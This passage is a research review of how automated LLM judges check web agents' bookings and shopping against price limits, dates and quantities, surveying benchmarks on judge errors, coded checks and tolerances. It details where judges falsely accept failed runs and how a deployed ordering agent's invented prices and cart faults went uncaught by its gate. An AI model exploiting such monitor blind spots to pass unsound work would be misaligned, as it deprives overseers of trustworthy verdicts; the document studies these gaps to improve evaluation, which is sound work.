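Both judges were less accurate in the last row, where a tax line in small print may be illegible. But they also received four times as many images as in the row above, so the extra clutter could equally explain the loss. Three full-resolution screenshots gave worse results than sixteen at quarter resolution, probably because the three often left out the page needed to decide.

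The same experiments indirectly test whether judges misread numbers. A phone app's UI tree lists the on-screen elements and their text, so a judge that receives it can read a price as text instead of from an image. If misread digits caused many wrong verdicts, adding the tree should raise accuracy. Adding it to three screenshots raised the Qwen judge's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.4. When GPT-5-mini also received the agent's stated reasoning, the tree raised its accuracy by 1.1 points.

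This suggests that misreading is not a major source of wrong verdicts overall. It doesn't rule out an effect on tasks with a price or a rating, because those may be a small share of the 931 runs. The documented cases also offer little evidence. Rosset and colleagues show an agent that copied the name "Cardon" from a page as "Caron", but that error involved letters rather than numbers, and the agent made it, not the judge.

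### Choosing the wrong figure

A hotel page can show a price per night, a price for the stay, a crossed-out old price, a tax, a cleaning fee, a deposit, and prices for other rooms. All of these may be legible, and several may be under €450, but the judge still has to identify which ones make up the total.

The nearest published match for this error is probably the 17 screens that looked right to the Qwen-based judges. Wang and colleagues describe judges that inferred success from a superficial resemblance without verifying the answer. This was also the most common cause of false acceptance with GPT-5-mini, at 8 of 18 runs. A confirmation page with the right hotel, the right dates and a price under €450 has that kind of resemblance to a successful result.

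A filter can mislead a judge in a similar way. Lù and colleagues describe a judge based on GPT-4o that relied on the agent's reasoning to conclude that the agent had applied a filter, and passed a failed run. Even a filter that the agent did apply may not show that the full price is within the limit. If the Lisbon site filters by listed price, a filter for "under €450" keeps the €418 room in the results, and the judge can see the right filter and a price within it, although neither includes the tax.

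People make this mistake too. An annotator working with Rosset and colleagues was checking an agent's search for weekly house cleaning. The agent had selected a "weekly" filter on one platform, so the annotator at first considered the requirement met. But the agent's final recommendation came from a different source, and nothing in the run confirmed that this provider offered weekly cleaning. The annotator noticed this only after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons.

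These cases show that the error happens but not how often, and none of them involves a judge picking the wrong amount when checking a price limit.

### Failing the comparison

A judge could also have the right total and still compare it incorrectly with the limit. There is little evidence that this happens often with numbers like 462 and 450.

*VisNumBench* (2025) manually sorted 120 wrong answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash into those where the model had misperceived the image and those where it had interpreted the image and the question correctly but still gave the wrong number. Sorting judges' errors the same way would be useful. The results would not carry over, though, because *VisNumBench* tests how well models estimate quantities in pictures, which is much harder than deciding whether one printed number is larger than another.

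Operator's trouble with ranges isn't clear evidence that language models compare numbers badly, either. Xue and colleagues link it to 2023 findings that language models are sensitive to numerical inputs, but an agent can overlook a limit or enter the wrong range without comparing any numbers.

A judge may also compare correctly and then forgive the €12, but that is a choice about strictness and not a failure of arithmetic.

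### Limits on text and limits on pages

IF-RewardBench's judges did better on numerical constraints than on stylistic ones, but those numerical constraints applied to the text being judged. A judge checking a reply's length may miscount the words, but it can't count the wrong reply. For the Lisbon booking, it has to pick the right amount from several that all look like prices.

MOSAIC, a benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, splits numeric checks along similar lines. Programs check limits on the text itself, such as a maximum of 25 words per sentence. GPT-4o-mini judges whether prices, percentages and product features in the text are correct, because a program can't check that by counting. Across all its judgments, GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 82% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 94% of the time. Those figures also cover matters such as tone, so they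 don't show how well it judged prices.

The difference between text and web pages therefore probably comes from finding and choosing the figures, not from arithmetic, since a current model can easily add 418 and 44. But the studies also used different judges, instructions and kinds of work, so the comparison is rough. A direct test would give the same judge the same price limit in four forms.

| What the judge receives | What it has to do |
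|---|---|
| "Total €462" | Compare |
| "Room €418, tax €44" | Add and compare |
| The full text of the room page | Choose the amounts, add and compare |
| A screenshot of the room page | Read the digits, choose the amounts, add and compare |

Each row adds one task to the row above, so if the miss rate jumps from one row to the next, the added task is probably the cause. As in the test of list length, each version also needs a matching one that meets the limit.

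### Extraction followed by a coded comparison

A developer can have the judge extract the figures and let a program do the arithmetic. The judge first records the quantity, the operator, the limit, the unit, and what the total must include, using only the instruction. It then records each amount in the run and its location. The program converts the units, adds the amounts, and compares the total with the limit.

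| Field | Entry for the Lisbon price limit |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Total price of the stay |
| Operator | Less than |
| Limit | 450.00 EUR |
| Must include | Room, taxes |
| Amounts found | Room 418.00 EUR, tax 44.00 EUR (screenshot 31) |
| Computed total | 462.00 EUR |
| Result | Broken |

This removes addition and comparison errors, which are probably the rarest kind. More importantly, it shows which figures the judge used. A judge that stops at €418 has to leave the tax entry blank, and the program can then block a "met" result. The same omission is easy to overlook in a free-form explanation.

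The method can't correct a wrong entry. If the judge misreads €44 as €14, the program computes €432 and accepts the booking. If the hotel charges a further city tax on arrival and the judge doesn't record it, the total is too low. A developer can at least check each entry against the screenshot it came from.

IF-CRITIC and ComplexBench both use programs to check exact limits in text, where the program can measure the quantity itself. On a web page, however, the result depends on whether the judge extracts the right amounts.

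The program also needs a way to handle missing evidence. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, checked car recommendations against official records and manufacturers' specifications. Of the 3,129 answers to requests that named a type of transmission or drivetrain, they confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 broke it. The other 2,739 stayed unresolved or fell into other categories, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car. A program that marked every answer without a proven violation as "met" would have passed nearly 99% of them, although the evidence supported only 11%.

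Prices raise the same problem, because one car model can have a different price for each configuration. Hallak and colleagues say that nobody can yet judge the budget requirement if the configuration or its price is unknown. A missing tax line in the Lisbon booking should likewise lead to a verdict of "unknown", and the system can then look for another screenshot or ask a person.

Coded checks can also fail. One prototype check built by Hallak and colleagues looks for invented facts by flagging any item that shares too few words with the user's request or contains a number that the request doesn't. It agreed with an assistant's reading of the answers in only 44 of 123 clear cases. Some of the false alarms occurred because the answer wrote a number from the request in a different format. The check also returns no flag when it can't find a list of facts to examine, so a failure to parse the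 answer looks the same as a clean result.

European price formats can cause worse errors. On many sites, "€1.050" means one thousand and fifty euros. A program that treats the point as a decimal point reads it as €1.05 and accepts it under any realistic budget.

A program's strictness also depends on its developer's choices. MOSAIC's programs score each response from 0 to 1 for how far it complies, and Purpura and colleagues count any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. If the score for the short-sentence constraint is the share of sentences within 25 words, a response passes even when half its sentences are too long. All seven models they tested scored above 99% on that constraint, and the lenient threshold may be part of the reason.

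### A 10% tolerance

Another prototype check in the product-advice study shows how a tolerance can let a violation through. The model restates the user's requirements before it recommends a car. The check compares the numbers in the model's list of firm requirements with those in the user's request, and passes each one that is within 10% of the user's number.

In an example from Hallak and colleagues, a user needs a vehicle for at least six passengers under $20,000. The model lists the requirements as at least five passengers and at most $20,000. Five differs from six by 16.7%, so the check flags the passenger requirement, but it passes the budget because both figures are $20,000.

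A budget of $21,900 in the list would still pass, because it is only 9.5% above $20,000. The model could then recommend a $21,500 car that fits its own list but exceeds the user's limit. Hallak and colleagues call the tolerance a prototype heuristic and say compliance has to be assessed against the user's exact requirement.

The check compares two versions of the limit and does not test the price of a car. If a later check on the price used the same tolerance, the two tolerances would compound. A recorded limit of $21,900 would then allow a car at $24,090, more than 20% over the user's budget.

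A tolerance in both directions can also flag harmless changes and pass harmful ones. If the user's budget is $20,000, the check flags a recorded budget of $17,000 because it is 15% too low, although every car under $17,000 is within the user's budget. It passes $21,900, which would let in cars the user can't afford. The check also misses off-by-one errors in whole numbers that are large enough. It catches five seats recorded instead of six, but it would miss eleven instead of twelve.

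The check doesn't flag another change in the worked example, from "under" $20,000 in the user's request to "at most" $20,000 in the model's list. The difference affects only a car priced at exactly $20,000, but a check that compares numbers without their operators would also pass "at most six passengers" in place of "at least six".

A 10% tolerance on the Lisbon booking would allow any total up to €495, and a hotel rated 7.7 when the user asked for 8.5. Even a 3% tolerance would allow a total of €462, which is 2.7% over the limit.

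Exact amounts don't need a percentage tolerance. A program can compare the booking with the limit in cents, 46,200 against 45,000, so that rounding errors in decimal arithmetic can't affect the result. If a site rounds its prices to whole euros, a displayed total of €450 could stand for €449.60 or €450.40. The program should then return "unknown" and look for the exact amount on the payment page.

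## Checking dates, durations and deadlines

A date check often needs a calculation too. For the Lisbon cancellation deadline, the judge has to subtract five days from the arrival date and compare the result with the 6 March on the room page. Dates also cause problems that prices don't, because people count days in more than one way and the right answer may depend on the day the agent ran.

### Bookings that are off by a day or a month

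Five days before the 12 March arrival is 7 March, so a deadline of 6 March is one day too early. A judge could miss this by counting five full days between the deadline and the arrival, 7 to 11 March, which makes 6 March look correct. If the judge instead counts 12 March as the first of the five days, it gets a deadline of 8 March. It would then reject this booking, but it would also reject one with the 7 March deadline the user asked for.

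The site's wording can also cause a judge to miss a violated deadline. "Free cancellation before 7 March" normally means until the end of 6 March, but a judge looking for 7 March will find that date on the page and may treat the requirement as met.

Now suppose the agent books the room from 12 March with check-out on 14 March. The stay touches three dates, so a judge that counts days will accept it as three nights. The correct count is

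nights = check-out date − check-in date = 14 − 12 = 2

and check-out should be on 15 March. Not every booking works this way. A three-day festival pass that starts on 12 March does end on 14 March, so the judge has to notice whether the user asked for days or nights.

The third case is a page that shows the arrival date as 03/04/2027, which means 3 April in most of Europe and 4 March in the United States. If the user asked for 3 April and the page uses the American order, a judge that assumes the European order will accept a booking 30 days early. The departure date may show which order the page uses. If it is 06/04/2027, the stay is three nights in the European order and 92 in the American. If it is 03/07/2027, the stay is three nights in the American order, and the agent has booked March. A weekday would also help, since 3 April 2027 is a Saturday and 4 March is a Thursday.

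Month ends complicate the subtraction. For an arrival on 3 March, five days earlier is 26 February in 2027 but 27 February in 2028, which is a leap year. Time zones can also affect deadlines. If the hotel accepts cancellations until 23:59 on 7 March in Lisbon, a user in New York has until 18:59 local time that day. The time difference is usually five hours, but it shrinks to four on 14 March 2027, when New York's clocks go forward two weeks before Lisbon's.

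### Why the judge needs the execution date

If the Lisbon user had written "next Friday" instead of a date, the judge would first have to work out which Friday that was. Some people mean the first Friday after today, and others mean the Friday of the following week.

| Day the agent ran | The coming Friday | Friday of the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22 February 2027 | 26 February | 5 March |
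| Wednesday 3 March 2027 | 5 March | 12 March |
| Monday 8 March 2027 | 12 March | 19 March |

A booking for 12 March is wrong on either reading of the instruction if the agent ran on 22 February, but it may be right if the agent ran on 3 or 8 March. A judge that receives only the instruction and the confirmation page gets the same input in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart, however good it is at arithmetic. It can only check that 12 March 2027 is a Friday.

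The judge may also assume the wrong date. If a developer runs the judge in June and it resolves "next Friday" against the current date, it will look for a booking in June. It should use the execution date, the day the agent did the work.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) supply that date in *DYNAREV*. DynaRev has 181 web tasks in which the user changes the request while the agent is working, for example by asking for nonstop flights after the first search results appear. A DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judge splits each constraint into claims it can check separately. It checks some claims against the agent's final message and others against the pages the agent saw, and the constraint is met only if every claim holds.

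All five of DynaRev's evaluation prompts contain the line "Task was executed on:" followed by the date, so the judge has the date when it writes the claims and can turn "next Friday" into, say, 12 March before it looks at any page. The agent's prompt templates have no such line. An agent that uses the wrong date could book the wrong Friday, and the judge could detect the error.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how verdicts change without the date, so it is unclear how many errors it prevents. The line also doesn't include a time zone. When it is 22:00 on 7 March in New York, it is already 8 March in Lisbon, so "tomorrow" could mean either 8 or 9 March.

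A prompt in *PACE* (2026), a project on hidden conflicts in user requests, instructs the model to resolve phrases such as "next Tuesday" against a reference date and then judge the resulting calendar date, not the wording. The model must mark a booking request as invalid if it resolves to a date in the past. For ambiguous phrases, the model must choose the most natural interpretation, but "next Friday" still has two possible meanings. A developer can avoid inconsistent verdicts by writing one convention into the prompt or by accepting both meanings.

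Putting a date in a prompt can have side effects. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six models and had GPT-5.4 compare the new answers with the old ones. For two small Llama models, GPT-5.4 preferred the original answers to those written with an optimised date in 83% and 85% of its decisive verdicts, and it showed no significant preference for the other four. The experiment varied the date only for the models that wrote the answers, so it is only a weak reason for caution about giving a judge the date, and a judge that has to resolve "next Friday" needs the date anyway.

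### How well language models calculate dates

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tests two skills that a judge needs for deadlines. In one task, the model adds 250 days to a date. In the other, it answers a yes-or-no question such as "If I need 250 days to prepare and start on 2 January 2028, will I be ready for an event on 27 August?" The answer is no, because the preparation ends on 8 September. The table gives the range of scores across prompts, with 100 questions per prompt. Guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no task.

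| Model | Adding 250 days | Deadline, no request to reason | Deadline, asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 24–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91–95% | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not tested | 54–68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57–95% | 49–50% | 96–98% |
| GPT-5 | 88–97% | 60–71% | 75–86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22–30% | 41–48% | 43–47% |

The prompt often made more difference than the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to chance on some prompts but answered every question correctly when asked to reason step by step. Gaere and von Wangenheim found that Anthropic's models wrote out their working only when asked, which probably explains the jump. A judge that has to return a bare "yes" or "no" for each constraint is in much the same position as the models in the third column. It may misjudge a deadline that it could check correctly if it were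 allowed to write out the calculation.

Asking models to reason didn't always help. It made no difference to GPT-4o-mini on deadlines, and Gemini 3 Flash did worse on addition when the prompt asked for reasoning or included worked examples. GPT-5 did much worse on deadlines than the smaller GPT-5-mini, for no obvious reason. These results come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

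When models failed at addition, they were typically off by more than 100 days. A judge that made such an error about the Lisbon deadline would probably produce an obviously wrong date. The yes-or-no scores are less informative about near misses. In the example above, the user would be 12 days late, so a model could miscalculate by a week and still answer correctly, whereas an error of one day changes the verdict on the Lisbon deadline.

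On the other hand, adding 250 days is much harder than subtracting 5. Gaere and von Wangenheim also trained a very small Qwen model on 10,000 examples of date addition. It got 90.5% right when adding 1 to 10 days, but only 7.4% when adding 1 to 250. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which includes a set of date problems, also treats counting within one month as easy, but describes mental calculation as unreliable for problems that cross month boundaries, involve leap years or require the weekday of an arbitrary date.

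Newer models have replaced all the systems in the table. DynaRev's agents, for example, include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's low scores are therefore weak evidence about a judge built today, but they are a reason for care with older benchmark results that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *SPAN* (2025) also tested older models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, so their 34.5% average on conversions between calendar systems is similarly weak evidence about current judges.

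Models may still struggle with harder clock and calendar problems. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests seven models on clock changes, time zones that differ by part of an hour, crossings of the date line, and week numbers. After training on the benchmark's own examples, models got 74.6% to 86.6% of its synthetic questions exactly right, but only 36.6% to 45.2% of a second set called HumanTime-500. In PRIMETIME, small trained Qwen models reached 99.3% on the deadline task, but their test questions came from the same generator as their training data. Training a small model to do a judge's date arithmetic is therefore riskier than PRIMETIME's figures suggest.

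### Splitting dates into tokens

One proposed cause of date errors is that models receive a date as tokens, whose boundaries may not match the day, month and year. The string 20250312 can become "202", "503" and "12", which splits the year across two tokens and joins its last digit to the month.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measure this with a date fragmentation ratio. It compares the model's tokens with an ideal split into day, month and year:

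*F* = 0.10 × (1 if a component is split) + 0.10 × (1 if separators are lost) + 0.05 × (number of extra tokens) + 0.30 × *θ*

Here *θ* is 0 when the two sets of tokens are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For example, 10271606 stands for 27 October 1606. The ideal tokens are 10, 27 and 1606, but Llama 3's tokenizer produces 102, 716 and 06. This split has no extra tokens and the string has no separators to lose, so *F* is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

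Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao found that accuracy tended to fall as fragmentation rose, with a correlation of −0.61 across time periods and −0.42 across date formats. GPT-4o-mini resolved 71.2% of dates written as DD/MM/YYYY but only 61.2% of those written as DDMMYYYY. It resolved 70.5% of dates from 2010 to 2025 but only 58.2% of later dates. A booking for March 2027 would be in the later group, although models with more recent training data may have less trouble with it.

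A later study suggests that fragmentation matters much less in English than in languages with little training data. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, made by translating 750 questions into four other languages and writing each one in four date formats. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa, −0.89 in Arabic and only −0.17 in English. Models seem able to reassemble the pieces of a date in languages they know well.

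In English, accuracy correlated more strongly (0.77) with how neatly a model's internal representation arranged the parts of a date in order, with all parts taken together. The models also differ in size and training, so these correlations don't establish a cause. The models also had to answer without reasoning, and GPT-4o got only 54.3% of the English questions right under these conditions.

A judge that reads "12 March 2027" on an English-language site is therefore unlikely to fail because of how the date is split into tokens. Compact dates may be riskier, for example when a judge takes the check-in date from a web address containing 20270312.

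### Little direct evidence about judges

None of these benchmarks asks a model to judge an agent's booking. Labelled collections of judges' errors don't fill that gap, because they are sorted by how the judge went wrong, not by the kind of constraint it missed. Lù and colleagues describe judges that trusted misleading reasoning or overlooked a detail of the instruction, and either kind of error could involve a wrong date. *OmniStepBench* (2026) sorts 143 unsupported positive judgments into five patterns, such as credit for a run that timed out or for a tool call that never happened. None of the patterns concerns dates, but the judges may still have misjudged some.

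The two fragmentation studies give some indirect evidence, because both used GPT-4o to mark the answers. GPT-4o was given a list of acceptable answers with each question, so it rarely needed to calculate anything. It agreed with people on 97% of 50 answers in the first study and 87% of 250 multilingual answers in the second. The 13% disagreement is high for such a simple task, but Bhatia and colleagues don't say how much of it came from accepting wrong answers.

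*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on whether documents were current, and included 48 answers that were correct for their date. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Gemma wrongly flagged none of these answers, and Claude flagged three. In a pilot, a Qwen judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 48. Adding two worked examples to its prompt, including one of a correct answer passing, cut that to 5. The Qwen judge was too strict about dates, unlike a judge that accepts a cancellation deadline that falls a day early.

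People make date errors too. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, describes a case where the judge correctly placed an event on a Saturday, but two human annotators marked the same answer wrong. The reference answer gave an inconsistent weekday, which may have misled them.

The link between weak date arithmetic and missed violations in bookings is therefore an inference, though a plausible one for older judges and for judges that answer without reasoning. A current model that can work through the calculation should easily handle three nights and five days. Its errors probably come more often from a missing execution date, an ambiguous date format or the wrong way of counting.

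### Normalising, calculating and quoting

A developer can reduce these errors by having the judge write every date in one format, such as 2027-03-12, and leaving the arithmetic to a program, as with prices. The date tools in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* would be enough to check the Lisbon booking.

| Call | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| date_diff("2027-03-06", "2027-03-12") | 6 | The deadline is 6 days before arrival, but the user allowed at most 5 |
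| date_diff("2027-03-12", "2027-03-14") | 2 | Check-out on 14 March gives two nights |
| day_of_week("2027-03-12") | Friday | The arrival date matches the weekday |

A program would do worse than a model at reading unusual date formats. In PRIMETIME, which uses deliberately messy dates such as "31#March#2026", the best of six date-parsing libraries read 36% of the dates correctly, while GPT-5 read 89% to 98%, depending on the prompt. A library would do better on an ordinary booking page, but the results still support having the model extract the dates and the program calculate with them.

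Normalising can also hide an ambiguity. Once the judge has written 03/04/2027 as 2027-04-03, nothing shows that the date might have been 4 March. The benchmarks offer little help here, because PRIMETIME leaves out all-numeric dates and *Date Fragments* accepts both readings. For the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, it counts both 18 November and 17 December 1997 as correct. A judge of a real booking has to choose one reading, so it should record what on the page supports that choice, or return "unknown".

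The judge should quote the date exactly and say where it appeared. DynaRev's prompts include similar requirements. The judge must cite specific text when it checks a claim against the agent's final message. For a page, it must summarise the evidence with short quotes or paraphrases, and it may not fill gaps from general knowledge. If no page supports a claim, the constraint counts as unmet, which guards against false acceptance but causes some false rejections.

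The quote for a claim about a booking should come from the page, not from the agent's message or actions. DynaRev gives the example of a train-ticket form with the departure date already filled in, which lets an agent search for tickets without choosing a date. The agent's actions would then look fine, but the page could still show a train on the wrong day.

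## Checking quantities that change over many steps

A price limit or a deadline stays the same during a run, but the number of items in a cart can change with every click. To check a quantity, a judge has to know what the agent added and removed, how many units each pack contains, and whether a repeated click took effect.

Suppose a user asks an agent to put twelve cans of sparkling water in a supermarket cart. The agent adds a six-pack and sets the quantity to two, which is correct. The page is slow to update, so the agent clicks "Add to cart" again.

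| Action | Packs in the cart | Cans |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a six-pack | 1 | 6 |
| Sets the quantity to two | 2 | 12 |
| Retries "Add to cart" | 3 | 18 |

The cart now holds 3 × 6 = 18 cans. A judge that treats the retry as failed will get 12 and accept the work. One that interprets "set the quantity to two" as adding two more packs will get 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 packs, or 24 cans, and reject the work for the wrong reason. A judge could also get 18 and still accept the work, because a cart with eighteen cans contains twelve. The checklist entry should therefore read "exactly twelve cans".

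### What the log and the last page show

The action log lists three clicks, but it may not record their results, so a judge that receives only the log can't determine whether the third click added a pack. The final cart page shows a quantity of 3, but if it lists the product as "Sparkling Water 330 ml", a judge that receives only this page can't determine whether that means three cans or three six-packs. A judge that receives both can take the pack size from the log and the quantity from the cart.

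In the closest published test, Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the log of each run, either alone or with the last page. They did not test the last page alone. The judge had to assess success and detect repetition cycles, in which an agent loops through actions without making progress.

| Judge's input | Precision on success | Recall on success | Recall on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
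| Log only | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Log and accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Log and screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Log, tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

Seeing the last page helped the judge recognise successful runs but did little to reduce false acceptances. The precision and recall figures imply that, compared with the log alone, the judge accepted about 10% fewer failed runs with the screenshot and about 13% more with the accessibility tree.

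The judge also overlooked far more repetition when it had a screenshot. This could matter for the cans because the retry repeated an action. However, the retry changed the cart, so it isn't a repetition cycle in this sense. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model, and few of the tasks may have involved quantities.

### Counting items on one page

A shopping cart usually shows its quantities, so the judge only has to read them. The judge has to count when a page shows only the items themselves, such as photos attached to a listing or rows marked "sent".

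Vision-language models often count badly. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), the best model reached only modest accuracy, and models had more trouble when an image contained several types of object. *CountVideoBench* (2026) summarises a test with simple geometric shapes in which models counted reliably as long as the shapes were all of one type.

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested how well seven vision-language models count objects under controlled conditions. The counts were highly sensitive to the number, type and arrangement of the objects, and to distractors. On a shopping page, a row of recommended products below the cart could act as a distractor. Alghisi and colleagues traced the errors to the last step, where the model turns its internal representation into an answer. Retraining only the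 output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%, so the models' internal representations may have contained more information about the number of objects than their answers showed.

These tests used images, but a web page also has text and structure. A program can count the "sent" labels in an accessibility tree, so a developer rarely needs a judge to count them in a screenshot.

### Keeping a running total

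When no page shows the total, the judge has to add up the changes itself. If it gets each update right with probability *p*, independently, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a correct total after *t* updates is *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per update, the chance is 67% after 40 updates and about 50% after 69.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models can do much worse than this. They gave models a list of words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running sum. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

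Models did much better on lookup or addition alone than on the combined task. They were also more likely to make mistakes when the history contained their earlier mistakes, so it is too optimistic to assume that errors are independent.

Reasoning models did not show this effect and completed far more steps. In a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. A current judge that reasons before it answers should therefore have no trouble with the arithmetic of three cart changes.

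Irrelevant text can also disrupt a model's count. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, process 400 records without reasoning and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20. In another experiment, Serval changed one number in the model's history by 10, and the model carried the error forward in every run. Reminding the model of the true count before each message corrected the error within two steps.

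A judge's task differs somewhat because it reads a finished run, whereas these models built up a history of their own answers. But a judge that writes a running total as it reads also relies on its own earlier figures, and the pages between two cart changes may act like Serval's irrelevant text.

The number of changes seems to matter more than how complicated the situation is. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), models became less accurate at tracking a situation as the number of changes grew. They did better when the test started from the situation that the early changes had produced. A judge may likewise do better if it starts from a cart page halfway through the run instead of from the first click.

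Agents also lose track of changing information. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data-analysis tasks, errors specific to long interactions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The largest group was early errors that spread to later steps, while failures to remember earlier information were less common. A judge that checks each step against the one before could miss an early error, because the later steps may all follow correctly from it.

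### Checking that a set is complete

Suppose a user asks an agent to message all five applicants for a job. The agent sends five messages, but two go to Ana and none to Eva. A judge that only counts messages finds the expected five and misses the violation. To catch it, the judge has to compare the list of applicants with the list of people who received a message.

The judge also needs the full list of applicants. If the page shows four names and hides the fifth behind a "Show more" button, an agent can message everyone it saw and still leave one out. Whether the set has to be complete depends on the instruction. In the Eventbrite task that Rosset and colleagues describe, the user wanted songs by "any" of the performers, so one was enough.

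To notice that Ana received two messages, the judge has to recognise a name from earlier in the run. Serval's experiment tested a similar skill by repeating some record codes and asking the model to flag the repeats. After step 200, the model missed 4 of 100 repeats when it had last seen the code 5 or 40 steps earlier, but 20 of 80 when it had last seen the code 150 steps earlier. It also mistook new codes for repeats 39 times after step 200, compared with once before. A judge that misses a repeat could count Ana twice, and a judge that mistakes a new name for a repeat could treat a necessary message as a duplicate.

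When Serval listed the already-seen codes before each step, the model made fewer errors recognising repeats, but in all 20 runs it lost count of the records. Extra information can therefore help with one part of a check and harm another.

Judges can also mistake a necessary repetition for an error. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), judges checked plans for household robots. In one plan for setting a table, the robot twice picked up a plate and placed it on the table. The judge marked the second pick-up for removal, although the robot was fetching a second plate. A judge that makes the same mistake could dismiss the last "Add to cart" click as a harmless repeat and accept 18 cans as 12.

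An agent can also find every item in a set but fail to give them to the user. One of Rosset and colleagues' tasks asked for a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent reached the right page and extracted the names, but left them out of its final answer. A human annotator at first thought the run was nearly correct and noticed the omission only after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons.

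There seems to be little direct evidence of how often judges accept incomplete sets. The closest evidence is that Lee and colleagues' judges tended to mark partly met constraints as "yes", but not all of those constraints concern sets.

### The food-ordering study

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They tested it on generated conversations in English and Mandarin, most with five to nine user turns. A built-in judge scored each conversation (called a round), and a separate gate decided whether it passed. An analyst also read the full transcripts and tool calls, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

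In one batch, this review confirmed nine patterns, and the automated system caught two of them. In a batch of 100 rounds, the review confirmed 23 defects, but the gate flagged none of the rounds. The first batch appears to be part of the second, based on how the rounds are numbered. If so, the gate can't have caught the two patterns, and they probably came from the judge's own record of low scores.

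The gate never used the judge's scores, so its zero failures don't show that the judge detected no problems. The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. The judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 rounds, and the gate passed all 125.

Of those notes, 105 concerned order confirmation or similar safeguards, and 9 concerned the cart or other stored information. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of these 114 notes under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the faults but had no suitable category for them. This is plausible, but they did not match the notes to confirmed defects, so some may be false alarms. The nine notes about the cart or other stored information are also too few to show much about how well the judge checked quantities.

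Zhang and colleagues distinguish faults that are visible in one turn from faults in information carried across turns. The table gives their rating of how well the judge catches some faults of each kind.

| Fault | What the judge has to compare | Judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Invented price or total | One turn and the cart data | Low |
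| Item the agent wrongly adds to the cart or claims is there | Several turns | Low |
| Agent mishandles the order confirmation | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent loses track of which order the user means | The whole session | Almost never |

In one conversation, the user asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm "my order", meaning the proposal from three turns earlier. The agent's last reply may look correct even if the agent has since lost or repriced that proposal. Similarly, in the example of the cans, each click is reasonable on its own, and the judge can find the fault only by adding the clicks up.

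The ratings are verbal judgments rather than measured rates, and even the faults visible in one turn are rated only "medium". People miss faults too. When two annotators independently labelled 80 rounds, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, and they agreed on 8 of these. The conversations also contained more complicated orders than real customers would place, so the gate would probably miss a smaller share of faults in ordinary use.

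A developer can sometimes correct a reported failure rate for a judge's known errors:

true failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of faulty rounds that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound rounds that it passes. With a sensitivity of 20% and perfect specificity, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. But the gate reported a rate of zero, so the formula gives zero or less, despite the 23 confirmed defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from a gate that flags nothing.

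### Items the user never asked for

Extra cans in a shopping cart violate a constraint on the checklist, but the checklist may have no constraint that rules out a delivery subscription in the same cart. A judge needs a separate check, like the Universal Verifier's, to catch the subscription.

Lù and colleagues asked judges to flag unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. Given only the log, the GPT-4o mini judge caught 76.4% of the runs with such actions, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct. Given a screenshot, it caught 31.9%, and its flags were correct no more often.

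These flags were probably little better than chance. The recall figures are consistent with 72 runs having side effects. If Lù and colleagues used all 1,106 runs in their test set, that is 6.5% of runs, which is also how often a program that flagged every run would be correct.

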